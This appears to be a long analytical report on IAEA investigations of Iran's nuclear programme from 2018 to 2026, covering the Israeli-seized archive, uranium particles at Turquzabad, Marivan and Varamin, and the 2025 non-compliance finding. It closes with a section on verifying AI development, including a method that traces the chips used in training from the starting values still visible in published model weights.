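Israel made a second selection when it decided what to show to whom. Only the governments with complete copies could correct for this. Journalists and researchers received what Israel considered important, and Israel wanted to prove that Iran had lied.

### What the archive added

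Arnold and colleagues compared what was publicly known before 2018 with what they learned in Israel, assuming that the documents they saw were accurate. These are some of the main differences.

| Subject | Before the archive | According to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unclear; perhaps only the option of a bomb | A decision to make five weapons and carry out an underground test |
| Progress by late 2003 | Feasibility and scientific studies; some skills | A finished design and preparations for manufacture |
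| Test chamber at Parchin | Known from satellite images and member states' reports | Many photographs of it, and a second chamber with X-ray equipment |
| Making uranium parts | Preparatory work | A tunnel at Parchin for a production plant, not yet equipped |
| Foreign experts | One from the Soviet weapons programme | More than a dozen, with no sign of help from governments |
| Neutron initiator | Reports from member states; no clear IAEA conclusion | Explosive tests with a compound of uranium and deuterium |
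| After 2003 | Some activities, but no coordinated effort | Coordinated efforts to fill technical gaps; nothing after the mid-2000s |

If the documents are genuine, the IAEA was wrong to conclude in 2015 that Iran had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. Iran had settled the design of a bomb but lacked the nuclear material for one, since hardly any of its centrifuges were running. The archive also helps with the dispute over Parchin. Its photographs show a test chamber, although inspectors found none in the building in 2015. The photographs would be stronger evidence if the IAEA matched them to the unusual floor and the ventilation system that its director general saw there.

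One document from the archive shows that a committee approved the making of nuclear weapons. Arnold and colleagues list Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president in 2018, among the committee's members at the time, but they note that the document does not name the members, so their identities must have come from other information.

The American reaction was divided. Pompeo wrote that the documents showed "beyond any doubt" that Iran had lied, while the White House said in a statement, quoted in The Iran Primer's *US Response to Israeli Claims on Iran*, that the facts were consistent with what the United States "has long known". Both statements were partly true. American intelligence had known for years that Iran had run a weapons programme but had missed some of the programme's extent. American and Israeli agencies had both seen the tunnel at Parchin without realising that it was connected to nuclear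 weapons.

Readers of the archive disagreed most about what happened in 2003. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. The foundation thinks the archive contradicts this, whereas Arnold and colleagues think it confirms that the major activities stopped. Both relied on much the same documents, which describe eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which officials split the work on the warhead into two parts. Universities would openly do whatever research had a plausible civilian purpose, and the rest would continue in secret. One participant defined the open work as activities "that could be explained as part of something else".

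Albright and colleagues inferred from a planning document that the goal of the new arrangement was still to finish building nuclear weapons. The document is good evidence of what the planners intended that summer, but it doesn't establish that Iran carried out the plan. The Yinhe's cargo list was also evidence of what somebody intended, yet the chemicals were not on the ship. Later documents would be needed to show whether Iran carried out the plan, and for how long, but the archive largely ends in the mid-2000s.

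The archive therefore contained almost nothing about current work. Albright and colleagues accepted that it did not settle the present state of Iran's programme, but argued that there was no evidence that Iran had ever fully halted it. That argument reverses the burden of proof, because a state can hardly document that it is doing nothing. Iran's careful preservation of the files does suggest that it wanted to be able to resume the work. Israeli officials added that about 70 per cent of the programme's staff had moved to its successor organisation, but they attributed this claim to other intelligence, not to the archive.

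Scott and Stewart (2019) point out in *Can the Iran nuclear deal survive as the IAEA investigates Israeli allegations?* that keeping such an archive was not in itself illegal. Neither the NPT nor the 2015 deal forbade Iran to keep records of past weapons work. However, Iran's safeguards agreement required it to declare all nuclear material. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that the archive revealed undeclared material. The officials did not show them the evidence, but inspectors could test the claim.

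### The second warehouse

On 27 September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad, a few kilometres from the first. He said that Iran had stored as much as 300 tons of equipment and material from its weapons programme there, in 15 shipping containers. He also said that in August Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material and spread it around Tehran.

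It is unclear whether a document in the archive led Israel to the warehouse. Arnold and colleagues discussed the site briefly with Israeli officials in January 2019 but saw no specific evidence beyond what had been in the speech. Iran began to empty the warehouse in the months after Netanyahu's April presentation of the archive, probably because it feared that Israel had found the warehouse too. Publishing the archive did little harm to Israel's sources, but it warned Iran to move whatever it had hidden at other sites.

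In *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019) found possible burn sites in satellite pictures from May and June 2018. Later pictures showed that almost all the containers were gone by 20 September, a week before the speech.

Amano replied to Netanyahu on 2 October without mentioning Turquzabad. In the *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* (2018), he said that the agency took no information at face value, sent inspectors to places "only when needed" and did not discuss such information in public. He added that inspectors had already visited every location in Iran that they needed to.

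Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu's office replied the same day in *PMO on the IAEA Statement 2 October 2018* (2018). "There is no reason to wait," it said, telling the IAEA to send monitors with Geiger counters at once. A Geiger counter might have detected 15 kilograms of uranium close by, but not the few specks the uranium could have left behind.

Inspectors visited the site under complementary access on 22 February 2019. Albright and colleagues report that by 21 December 2018 somebody had spread a light-coloured material, possibly soil or crushed rock, where containers had stood and where fires had apparently burned. From about 26 December, heaps of rubble covered most of the same areas. The heaps reached their greatest volume by 19 February and were gone by October 2019. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a scrap yard to cover those spots just before the inspectors arrived and then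 clear them, though the images cannot show why anyone put rubble there, and a scrap yard may have ordinary reasons for doing so.

The samples still contained uranium. The IAEA's Board heard at a special meeting on 7 November 2019 that inspectors had found particles of natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that the uranium had its natural mix of isotopes but people had processed it. The IAEA did not name the site publicly, but Iran's atomic energy spokesman did, while playing down the result.

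### Was the IAEA too slow?

The foundation, among the fiercest critics of the delay, argued in August 2019 that the IAEA had no excuse for inaction, and that its leaders hesitated to look for violations because finding them might bring down the nuclear deal. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's decision, within three months, to call a special Board meeting to report undeclared uranium at the site Netanyahu had named.

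Albright and colleagues made a narrower and better complaint. They write that Israel quietly told the IAEA about the warehouse in the summer of 2018, while containers were still there, and that the agency lost an opportunity by not asking to visit. This matters much more than the five months between Netanyahu's speech and the inspection, because almost all the containers had gone by the time he spoke. The later delay gave Iran time to cover the ground, but the samples still revealed uranium.

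Scott and Stewart write that the agency waited because, after the Iraq war, its Board expected caution with intelligence from a single state. Some members thought that the United States and Israel might try to deceive it. The IAEA would ask for access to a place outside declared nuclear sites only if it had corroborating information of its own. Amano's statement was less strict, since he promised a rigorous review but did not rule out a visit based on a tip alone.

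The IAEA had good reasons to be cautious in 2018. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was campaigning against the nuclear deal, and Iran was letting inspectors in under an Additional Protocol that it applied only provisionally. If the IAEA had rushed to inspect the site, which Iran first described as a carpet-cleaning business, and found that it was one, Iran would have had a better excuse to refuse the next request. Arnold and colleagues also thought that the agency had to avoid looking like a tool of Israeli or American intelligence. That danger grew once Netanyahu had publicly demanded an inspection, because a visit a few days later would have made the agency seem to be following his orders.

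But this reasoning fits the archive better than the warehouse. The IAEA needed months to judge 55,000 pages about events before 2004, and the pages would not change in that time, whereas the containers could be removed from the warehouse at any moment. The agency needed little evidence to ask for access, and it could have checked Israel's tip against commercial satellite pictures in a few days. The pictures would not have shown what the containers held, but they would have shown somebody removing them soon after the archive became public. If the warehouse had held nothing suspicious, a quiet visit would have done little harm, as the IAEA had learned at Yongbyon in 1992.

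The criticism of the summer's delay looks justified if Israel's tip was specific and came in time. Outsiders cannot check this, because Albright and colleagues do not say on which day Israel passed on the information or how detailed it was, and Amano would not discuss it. A prompt request might also have failed, because Iran could have driven the containers away during the notice period. But Iran would have had to move them in a hurry, with satellites overhead and inspectors on their way, much as Iraq did at Fallujah in 1991.

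The agency's silence made it harder to judge. Amano said in October that inspectors had visited every location they needed to visit, but this assurance was of little use because the agency alone decided which visits it needed. The agency used almost the same words in a report dated 22 February 2019, the day its inspectors went to Turquzabad. Secrecy could still stop Iran from learning the agency's plans, but it no longer protected Israel, which had already made its accusation public.

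### What the particles could prove

The particles were the first evidence in this affair that did not depend on trusting Israel, because inspectors had collected the samples themselves. The finding would stand even if the entire archive were false, and it supported Israel's central claim about the site, that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment there. Few warehouses in Tehran would have produced the same result, so Israel's source on Turquzabad evidently had some real knowledge of the site.

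Iran's spokesman offered another explanation, saying that "particles can fly anywhere" and that a private company owned the site. According to Albright and colleagues, the particles did not match uranium from Iran's declared facilities. If that is right, Iran would still have had undeclared processed uranium, even if the wind had carried the particles to the site. Iran's later suggestion of sabotage would be a more serious answer, because it would explain both the uranium and its presence there.

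Diplomats also said that the uranium in two of the particles had been processed no later than 2004. Laboratories can date uranium much as they dated North Korea's plutonium, by measuring what has built up through decay since its last purification. For example, they can measure thorium-230, which forms from the rare isotope uranium-234. In a particle of natural uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across, only about 30 atoms of thorium-230 would form in 15 years. A particle five times as wide has 125 times the volume and would contain nearly 4,000, which is much easier to measure.

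The method assumes that processing removed all the earlier decay products. If some remained, the particles would look older than they are, which could weaken one of the arguments against an innocent origin. Albright and colleagues ruled out discarded equipment from the Gchine uranium mine partly because its mill did not begin full operations until 2006, after the reported date of the particles. Their other argument, that the particles had gone through more processing than a simple ore mill carries out, does not depend on the date.

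This evidence could not confirm several of Israel's claims. A few particles cannot show whether the warehouse had held 15 kilograms of uranium or only some dirty equipment. They also cannot show what the equipment was for, because uranium oxide is a step towards both reactor fuel and bomb parts. The dates, if correct, point to the years of the old weapons programme and not to new work, although somebody had stored the material long afterwards. The particles make Israel a more believable supplier of intelligence, but they do not authenticate the archive, because a government that is right about a warehouse could still pass on forged documents.

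Finding no uranium would have been just as hard to interpret. According to the archive, Iranian engineers practised on tungsten instead of uranium, apparently so that inspectors would find no contamination. Swabs from their workshops could therefore show no uranium even if every document about the workshops were true.

To learn more, the inspectors needed the containers and whatever had been in them. By November 2019, Iran had not let them examine any of it, and the IAEA was still asking where the particles had come from.

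## Iran, 2020–2026: refused access, the non-compliance finding and the leak accusations

In 2019, while Iran was failing to explain the particles from Turquzabad, the IAEA asked it about three other places where it suspected undeclared nuclear work in or before 2003. This investigation began after Israel gave the agency the stolen archive, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. One of the places was Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had levelled years before. The agency asked to visit the other two: an industrial site at Varamin, near Tehran, and a place it called Marivan, where it thought Iran had tested explosives.

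### Marivan and Varamin

Iran kept inspectors out of both places until late August 2020. It later argued in a note that the IAEA circulated to its members, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that the agency's requests had no legal basis because it had given insufficient reasons for them. Iran also called the documents about Varamin fabrications and blamed Israel for much of the case against it. The IAEA maintained in a report to its Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), that it had sent Iran the detailed information behind its questions.

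Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the letters. But the Additional Protocol only requires the IAEA to state its reasons, and sets no standard of proof for them. If Iran were right, the agency would have to prove a document was true before it could visit the site to check the document's claims.

In June 2020 the Board urged Iran to cooperate fully. On 26 August Iran and the IAEA issued a joint statement, and Iran then let the inspectors in. It called this a voluntary act of good faith, and so avoided conceding that information from an enemy's secret service could oblige it to open a site. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under which the IAEA had requested the visits.

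Iran used the delay at Marivan to hastily raze the buildings of a support area after the IAEA's first request in 2019, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium at Marivan and Varamin.

The inspectors had now found processed uranium at all three suspected sites they had visited, including Turquzabad. In Iraq, by contrast, about 30 tips had led to no weapons of mass destruction. If one innocent industrial site in twenty had such particles, three innocent sites would all have them only once in 8,000 cases. This assumes the sites are unrelated, but it gives a strong reason to think that whoever supplied the information knew where Iran's uranium had been. The main alternative is that somebody planted the uranium, as Iran later claimed about two of the three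 sites.

### Why the IAEA stopped asking about two places

The IAEA could take no useful samples at Lavisan-Shian, the site Iran had cleared most thoroughly. From other information, it concluded that Iran had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal there and chemically processed the flakes. It gave Iran this assessment in January 2022 and declared the issue "no longer outstanding", saying that Iran was providing no information, the site was gone and too much time had passed.

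Inspectors had found particles of depleted uranium at Marivan. Depleted uranium contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Iran said that another state had contaminated the site when it ran a mine and a chemical laboratory there. In 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a "possible" explanation, which is a low standard, and stopped asking about the particles.

The IAEA still believed that Iran had tested explosives there with protective shielding, to prepare for using neutron detectors. These positions are compatible because a safeguards agreement covers nuclear material. Iran had to account for the uranium, but the agreement did not require it to declare an explosion that involved no nuclear material.

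Iran offered no comparable explanation for Varamin or Turquzabad. The IAEA thinks Varamin was a pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore and converted it into other compounds between 1999 and 2003. The particles found there were consistent with this work. Iran said the site was used to extract sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until this became uneconomic in 2004.

At Turquzabad the inspectors found natural, slightly depleted and low-enriched uranium. Some of the enriched particles contained uranium-236, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The IAEA believes that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. But it concedes that the work at Varamin does not explain the enriched and depleted particles, so some of these must have come from elsewhere.

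A further question arose from the IAEA's own accounts. Between 1995 and 2000 Iran made uranium metal in undeclared experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. In 2014 the IAEA attributed a shortfall at this laboratory to measurement uncertainty. When Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste at another plant in 2022, inspectors checked the amount and found that the waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared.

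Dissolving the waste probably made the measurement more accurate. Solid waste is uneven, so a sample from one lump may not represent the rest, but a well-mixed solution is the same throughout. If a hypothetical measurement of 300 kilograms could be wrong by 7 per cent, a loss of 21 kilograms might go unnoticed, compared with only 1.5 kilograms if the possible error were 0.5 per cent. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the missing uranium, and it later raised its estimate of how much was missing. Iran replied that the agency's calculation was "not correct".

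### The report of May 2025 and Iran's reply

In November 2024 the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. The IAEA concluded that three of the places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright and colleagues identify the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. The agency thought Iran had kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018.

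Grossi told the Board that the agency had reached its conclusion by evaluating "all available safeguards-relevant information", as The National (2025) reported. That phrase covers swabs, satellite pictures and stolen files. The table separates these sources as far as possible. Its third column is partly inferred, because it lists details that neither a swab nor a satellite could have supplied.

| Place | What the IAEA concluded | Details that probably came from documents or photographs | Evidence from samples, measurements or satellites | What Iran says the IAEA never gave it or asked it |
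|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran made small neutron sources from uranium metal and tested them with explosives | The drilled disc; tests on 15 February and 3 July 2003 | Site levelled, so no samples; uranium missing from the laboratory's accounts | Any document on the disc; any discussion of the neutron sources |
| Marivan | Four tests of full-scale hemispherical explosive systems in 2003; plans for a test with uranium | Photographs of housings for neutron detectors | Depleted uranium; demolished buildings | Nothing specific; Iran disputes the photographs |
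| Varamin | A pilot plant for converting uranium, which Iran emptied in 2003–2004 | Equipment sorted by contamination into 13 containers; small cylinders for uranium gas | Particles consistent with conversion; most buildings demolished in 2004 | Any question about the cylinders and equipment |
| Turquzabad | A store for material or equipment from Varamin and the Tehran laboratory | Possibly what some of the containers held | Several kinds of uranium; containers arriving and leaving from 2010 to 2018 | The match between its particles and the laboratory's; the link to Lavisan-Shian |

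Iran replied on 3 June in an 18-page note, arguing that the main assessments were "entirely derived" from Israeli documents and claims. It added that no impartial agency could rely on information from a state that had sabotaged Iran's facilities and assassinated its scientists. The complaint about Israel's motives is fair, but "entirely" is wrong, because Iran itself spent several paragraphs trying to explain uranium that IAEA inspectors had collected.

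Iran had a better argument about the claims it said it was reading for the first time. If the IAEA had never asked about the gas cylinders at Varamin, it had published a conclusion without hearing Iran's answer. The particle match matters even more, because it connects Turquzabad to a known Iranian laboratory and depends on measurements that Iran could try to repeat. Iran noted that the IAEA claimed in a footnote to have informed it of the match, but insisted that it had received nothing. The agency could have answered by giving the date it sent the results.

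But Iran's reply also listed the uranium disc among the new claims, although the IAEA had given Iran its assessment of the disc in January 2022. The agency had reported suspicions about a neutron initiator even earlier, in its 2011 annex.

Iran objected that the laboratory's uranium had been under IAEA seal since 2003. The seals make it unlikely that anyone removed uranium after that year, but they cannot show how much was there when inspectors applied them, three years after the experiments ended. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA thinks the metal for the neutron sources came from about ten kilograms Iran had made in these experiments. It cannot tell whether Iran has used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or still has it.

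Iran had a stronger case when it complained that the IAEA had relied on a single poor satellite picture to trace containers from Varamin to Turquzabad. A year earlier, in comments published by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran had pointed out that thousands of similar containers were moving around the country. A picture of an ordinary container is weak evidence of where it came from. The IAEA said its samples supported the link between the two sites, but particles of natural uranium at both would be consistent with many routes between them.

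The photographs from Marivan may not be independent evidence. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA found signs of identical detector housings at Lavisan-Shian and Marivan. If one government supplied the evidence for both sites, the match shows only that its material is consistent. The evidence would be much stronger if the inspectors had found such a housing themselves, but they could not enter the control bunker at Marivan during their visit, and Iran later demolished it. Iran said the site had been a depot for defusing old munitions, which would explain explosions but not the shape of the explosive systems the IAEA described.

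Iran's reply also places the bunker at Abadeh, hundreds of kilometres from the town of Marivan in western Iran. This fits the IAEA's 2015 correction about where the test took place.

Inspectors found no sodium sulphate at Varamin, but Iran argued that it could still have been extracted there. That is reasonable, because the salt dissolves easily in water and the work had stopped 16 years before the inspectors came, but it does not explain the uranium. Iran also said that it had altered only one building, whereas the IAEA reported that Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Old satellite pictures should be able to show which is right.

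Iran's legal argument was that the Board had closed the file in December 2015. In the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, Kelsey Davenport answered that the Board had then closed an inquiry into weapons work, while the new investigation concerned nuclear material that Iran had never declared. Iran could account for the material without confessing to a weapons programme. This answer is convincing on the uranium, but the IAEA also included explosive tests at Marivan and neutron sources in its report, which made it harder to separate undeclared material from weapons work.

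Iran also pointed to the IAEA's finding that it had no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared structured programme.

### The sabotage explanation

In June 2023 Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to find the source of the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad. By 2025 it attributed them to sabotage. It said it had presented traces of this to the IAEA's head of safeguards on 28 May, and offered further information about a "sabotage network" later.

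Iran's suggestion that a saboteur planted the uranium found at Turquzabad could be true. Israeli agents had broken into a warehouse a few kilometres away in January 2018, and Israel knew about Turquzabad months before the inspectors arrived. A saboteur would have needed very little uranium, because the laboratory looks for microscopic particles. Iran added that cameras were installed at Turquzabad only after the media had mentioned the place, so they could not have recorded an earlier intruder.

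However, the saboteur would have needed the right uranium. The particles at Turquzabad were of several kinds, and diplomats had dated two of them to 2004 or earlier. If the IAEA is right about the match, some had the same signature as uranium from the laboratory in Tehran. The saboteur would have had to obtain old Iranian uranium or a good substitute, and then leave a different mixture at Varamin. A secret service with an agent in the laboratory could have done this, but contaminated equipment leaking dust is a much simpler explanation.

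The containers could provide a better test, because dust in a welded seam or under old paint would be difficult to plant, and clean containers would help Iran's case. In August 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it had dismantled all of them at Turquzabad and would provide information about where the pieces had gone. By February 2025 it had not provided that information. The agency believed that some containers had left the site intact in 2018, while Iran said it had shown officials footage of how quickly workers could take one apart. The footage may show that Iran had time to dismantle the containers, but the IAEA would need the pieces to confirm that it did.

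Iran has not published evidence of sabotage. It says it showed traces to the IAEA's head of safeguards, but they did not persuade the agency. Sabotage remains possible but unlikely.

### The Board's finding and Israel's attack

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to an archive summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution cited Iran's failure to give technically credible explanations for the particles, or to say where the nuclear material and contaminated equipment were. It also cited Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one.

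As it had with North Korea in 1993, the Board relied heavily on what Iran had failed to do. A government that distrusted every Israeli document could still have voted for the resolution because of the samples and the unanswered questions. It would have found the IAEA's account of the neutron sources harder to accept, because that account depended much more on information from others.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, the day after the vote. This timing does not show that the finding caused the attack. Israel must have begun preparing a campaign of that size before the vote, and The Jerusalem Post had already written that a collapse of the nuclear talks between Iran and the United States could lead to an Israeli strike. The finding may still have influenced when Israel attacked. Davenport had warned that a resolution during the talks, however justified, could cause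 escalation and raise the risk of conflict. The finding concerned Iran's cooperation since 2019 over old nuclear work, and the IAEA had not reported that Iran was building a bomb.

The attack also stopped inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June, and the visit was due the following day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and at the end of the month the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country for their safety.

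### Accusations of leaks in both directions

In its May report the IAEA also said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents, according to Middle East Online's *Grossi says Iran obtaining IAEA documents is 'bad'*. Albright and colleagues write that these included questions inspectors planned to ask on coming visits, and that the IAEA did not discuss how Iran had obtained the documents. Iran replied that the accusation was slander without proof and demanded that the agency withdraw it.

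The IAEA has not published its evidence, but some older evidence is public. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported on confidential IAEA documents that had circulated among senior Iranian officials between 2004 and 2006. The newspaper relied on Middle Eastern intelligence officials for this account, according to a copy of the article reposted by Human Rights Voices. According to AIJAC, an Australian group that supports Israel, a set of 114 pages went to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of Iran's weapons project, and to other officials. On several documents, somebody had written notes in Farsi expressing gratitude to "intelligence methods".

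Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, called the report "additional proof" that Iran was trying to get nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post. The report was better evidence that Iran wanted to find out what the inspectors knew, and a state with nothing to hide might want that too.

It is unclear whether the IAEA was referring to these documents in 2025 or to later ones. In either case, the IAEA had written them, so it could authenticate the copies far more easily than anything in the archive, just by comparing them with its own files. This makes the accusation that Iran had the documents more believable than most claims that rest on secret evidence. However, the IAEA could not authenticate the Farsi notes this way.

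A state that knows the inspectors' questions in advance can prepare consistent answers and clear out the building they want to inspect. The greater harm may be that other states share less intelligence with the agency, because if Iran could read the agency's files, any state that supplied documents had to assume Iran might read those too.

Iran's supporters make the opposite accusation, that the IAEA has passed confidential information to Israel. The public evidence for this is poor. The claim appears in an unsigned encyclopaedia article, *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, which links it to years of work by Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran did not make the accusation in its official reply of 3 June, although it complained at length there about information passing from Israel to the IAEA.

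After the American use of UNSCOM for eavesdropping, nobody can dismiss such a claim merely because it is insulting. Assessing it requires knowing what kind of document Israel had. As a member of the IAEA, Israel receives the reports that the agency sends to all its members. These reports also leak often. Reuters saw the confidential report of May 2025 on the day of its release, and an Iranian news site published the text of another in November 2026. It would be much more serious if Israel had an inspector's notes or a list of Iranian scientists.

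Iran had complained about this before, telling the IAEA in 2021 that the release of classified safeguards information was a "very highly sensitive matter" for a state's national security. If Iran has a document proving that the agency helped Israel, it may hesitate to show the document for fear of exposing its source.

### No inspectors

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of November 2026. On 20 November the Board asked for reports on the amount, form and location of Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

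The request was routine for an inspectorate, but Iran had an unusual reason to resist it. The reports were to go to the Board and the Security Council, and the United States, which had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June, sat on both. Iran now faced its own disclosure dilemma, because proving that it had not diverted its uranium could reveal the uranium's location to a government that might bomb it. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable and practically impossible.

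The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its verification work. It had been using commercial satellite images to watch the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran stored highly enriched uranium. The images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance, but not what the vehicles carried. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July.

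On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026), 15 months after finding it non-compliant. The resolution's sponsors said that the Board had repeatedly given Iran more time and that Iran had most recently responded by giving inspectors no access at all (statement published by the UK government, 2026). Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution. China, Russia and Niger voted against it and eight abstained (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The newspaper described new sanctions as unlikely because China and Russia have vetoes. Tehran rejected the decision as political and unlawful (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

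On 13 November Grossi reported that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency lacked the information to judge, so this does not mean that Iran has diverted any. It last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. Five days after the report Grossi said that the agency had been unable to track the stock for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. In October he had seen no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities.

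Iran still let inspectors into the Bushehr power plant but refused access everywhere else. Tabnak's text describes inspectors working at Bushehr in September and October, while JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* mentions only a visit from 12 to 15 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards a return and offered to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security.

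Iran had already said in a letter of 3 November that inspections would not resume while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, or until the "root causes" of the situation had been dealt with. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, added in a television interview that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

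The IAEA still does not know exactly where the new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. A member state's intelligence service may know and could give the agency the coordinates, but inspectors could not check them on the ground.

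## 2024–2026: accusations about AI and proposals for inspecting on them

The IAEA still has a legal right to inspect the plant at Isfahan, although it cannot exercise that right. No inspectorate has a comparable right over AI. By December 2026 no government had announced an agreement that would let an international body inspect AI development on suspicion. The European Union can demand information from companies that offer AI models in its market, but it does so as a market regulator, not to check whether one state is keeping its promises to another.

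In September 2026 the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, at least agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before leaving for China in September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

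This has produced little that an inspector could use. Bessent said afterwards that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it. At a summit in Shenzhen the same week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The incident channel will carry only what each government chooses to report, so Washington would not learn from it which chips a Chinese company was using, the subject of a specific American accusation earlier in the year.

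### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

AI companies train a large model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. American rules bar shipments of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, the Blackwells, to China. On 23 February 2026, a senior American official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had nevertheless trained its latest model on Blackwells, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

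The official thought the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and predicted that the company would remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model. But the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. A fuller version of the report, The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, includes the Chinese replies. The embassy in Washington objected to the "politicizing" of trade and technology, and Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she was not aware of the circumstances. DeepSeek did not respond. None of them denied the charge, but the official had not published any evidence.

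The claim named a company, a region and a type of chip that engineers could recognise, so an inspectorate could have used it to request a visit. No inspectorate existed, and the claim instead became part of a debate in Washington about whether to sell China the H200, a less advanced chip. Saif Khan, a former White House official, said that Chinese companies' reliance on "smuggled Blackwells" showed why H200s would be a lifeline for them, although the official who made the original claim had declined to say whether the chips were smuggled.

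### A trace in the weights

Technical evidence became public nine months later, from outside the government. A small nonprofit group led by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* on 12 November 2026.

A model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Before training, a program sets them to seemingly random values, which training then adjusts. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* explains that an algorithm called Philox generates these starting values. Philox works from a number called the seed, and the chip divides the work among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of values on a chip with a different number of cores. Training does not completely erase the starting values, so the researchers could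 recover traces of them from weights that companies had published. They then searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduced those traces.

Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including both versions of DeepSeek's V4. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the previous generation. In a search that large, the best match by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Two of the six, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, started from the same seed, so the second may be a further-trained copy of the first and adds little evidence.

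These traces are the closest AI equivalent of the uranium particles at Turquzabad, and in one way they are better evidence. Outsiders had to rely on the IAEA and its laboratories to analyze the particles, and Iran could suggest that a saboteur had planted them. The Chinese companies published these weights themselves, and anybody with enough computing power can download them and repeat the search.

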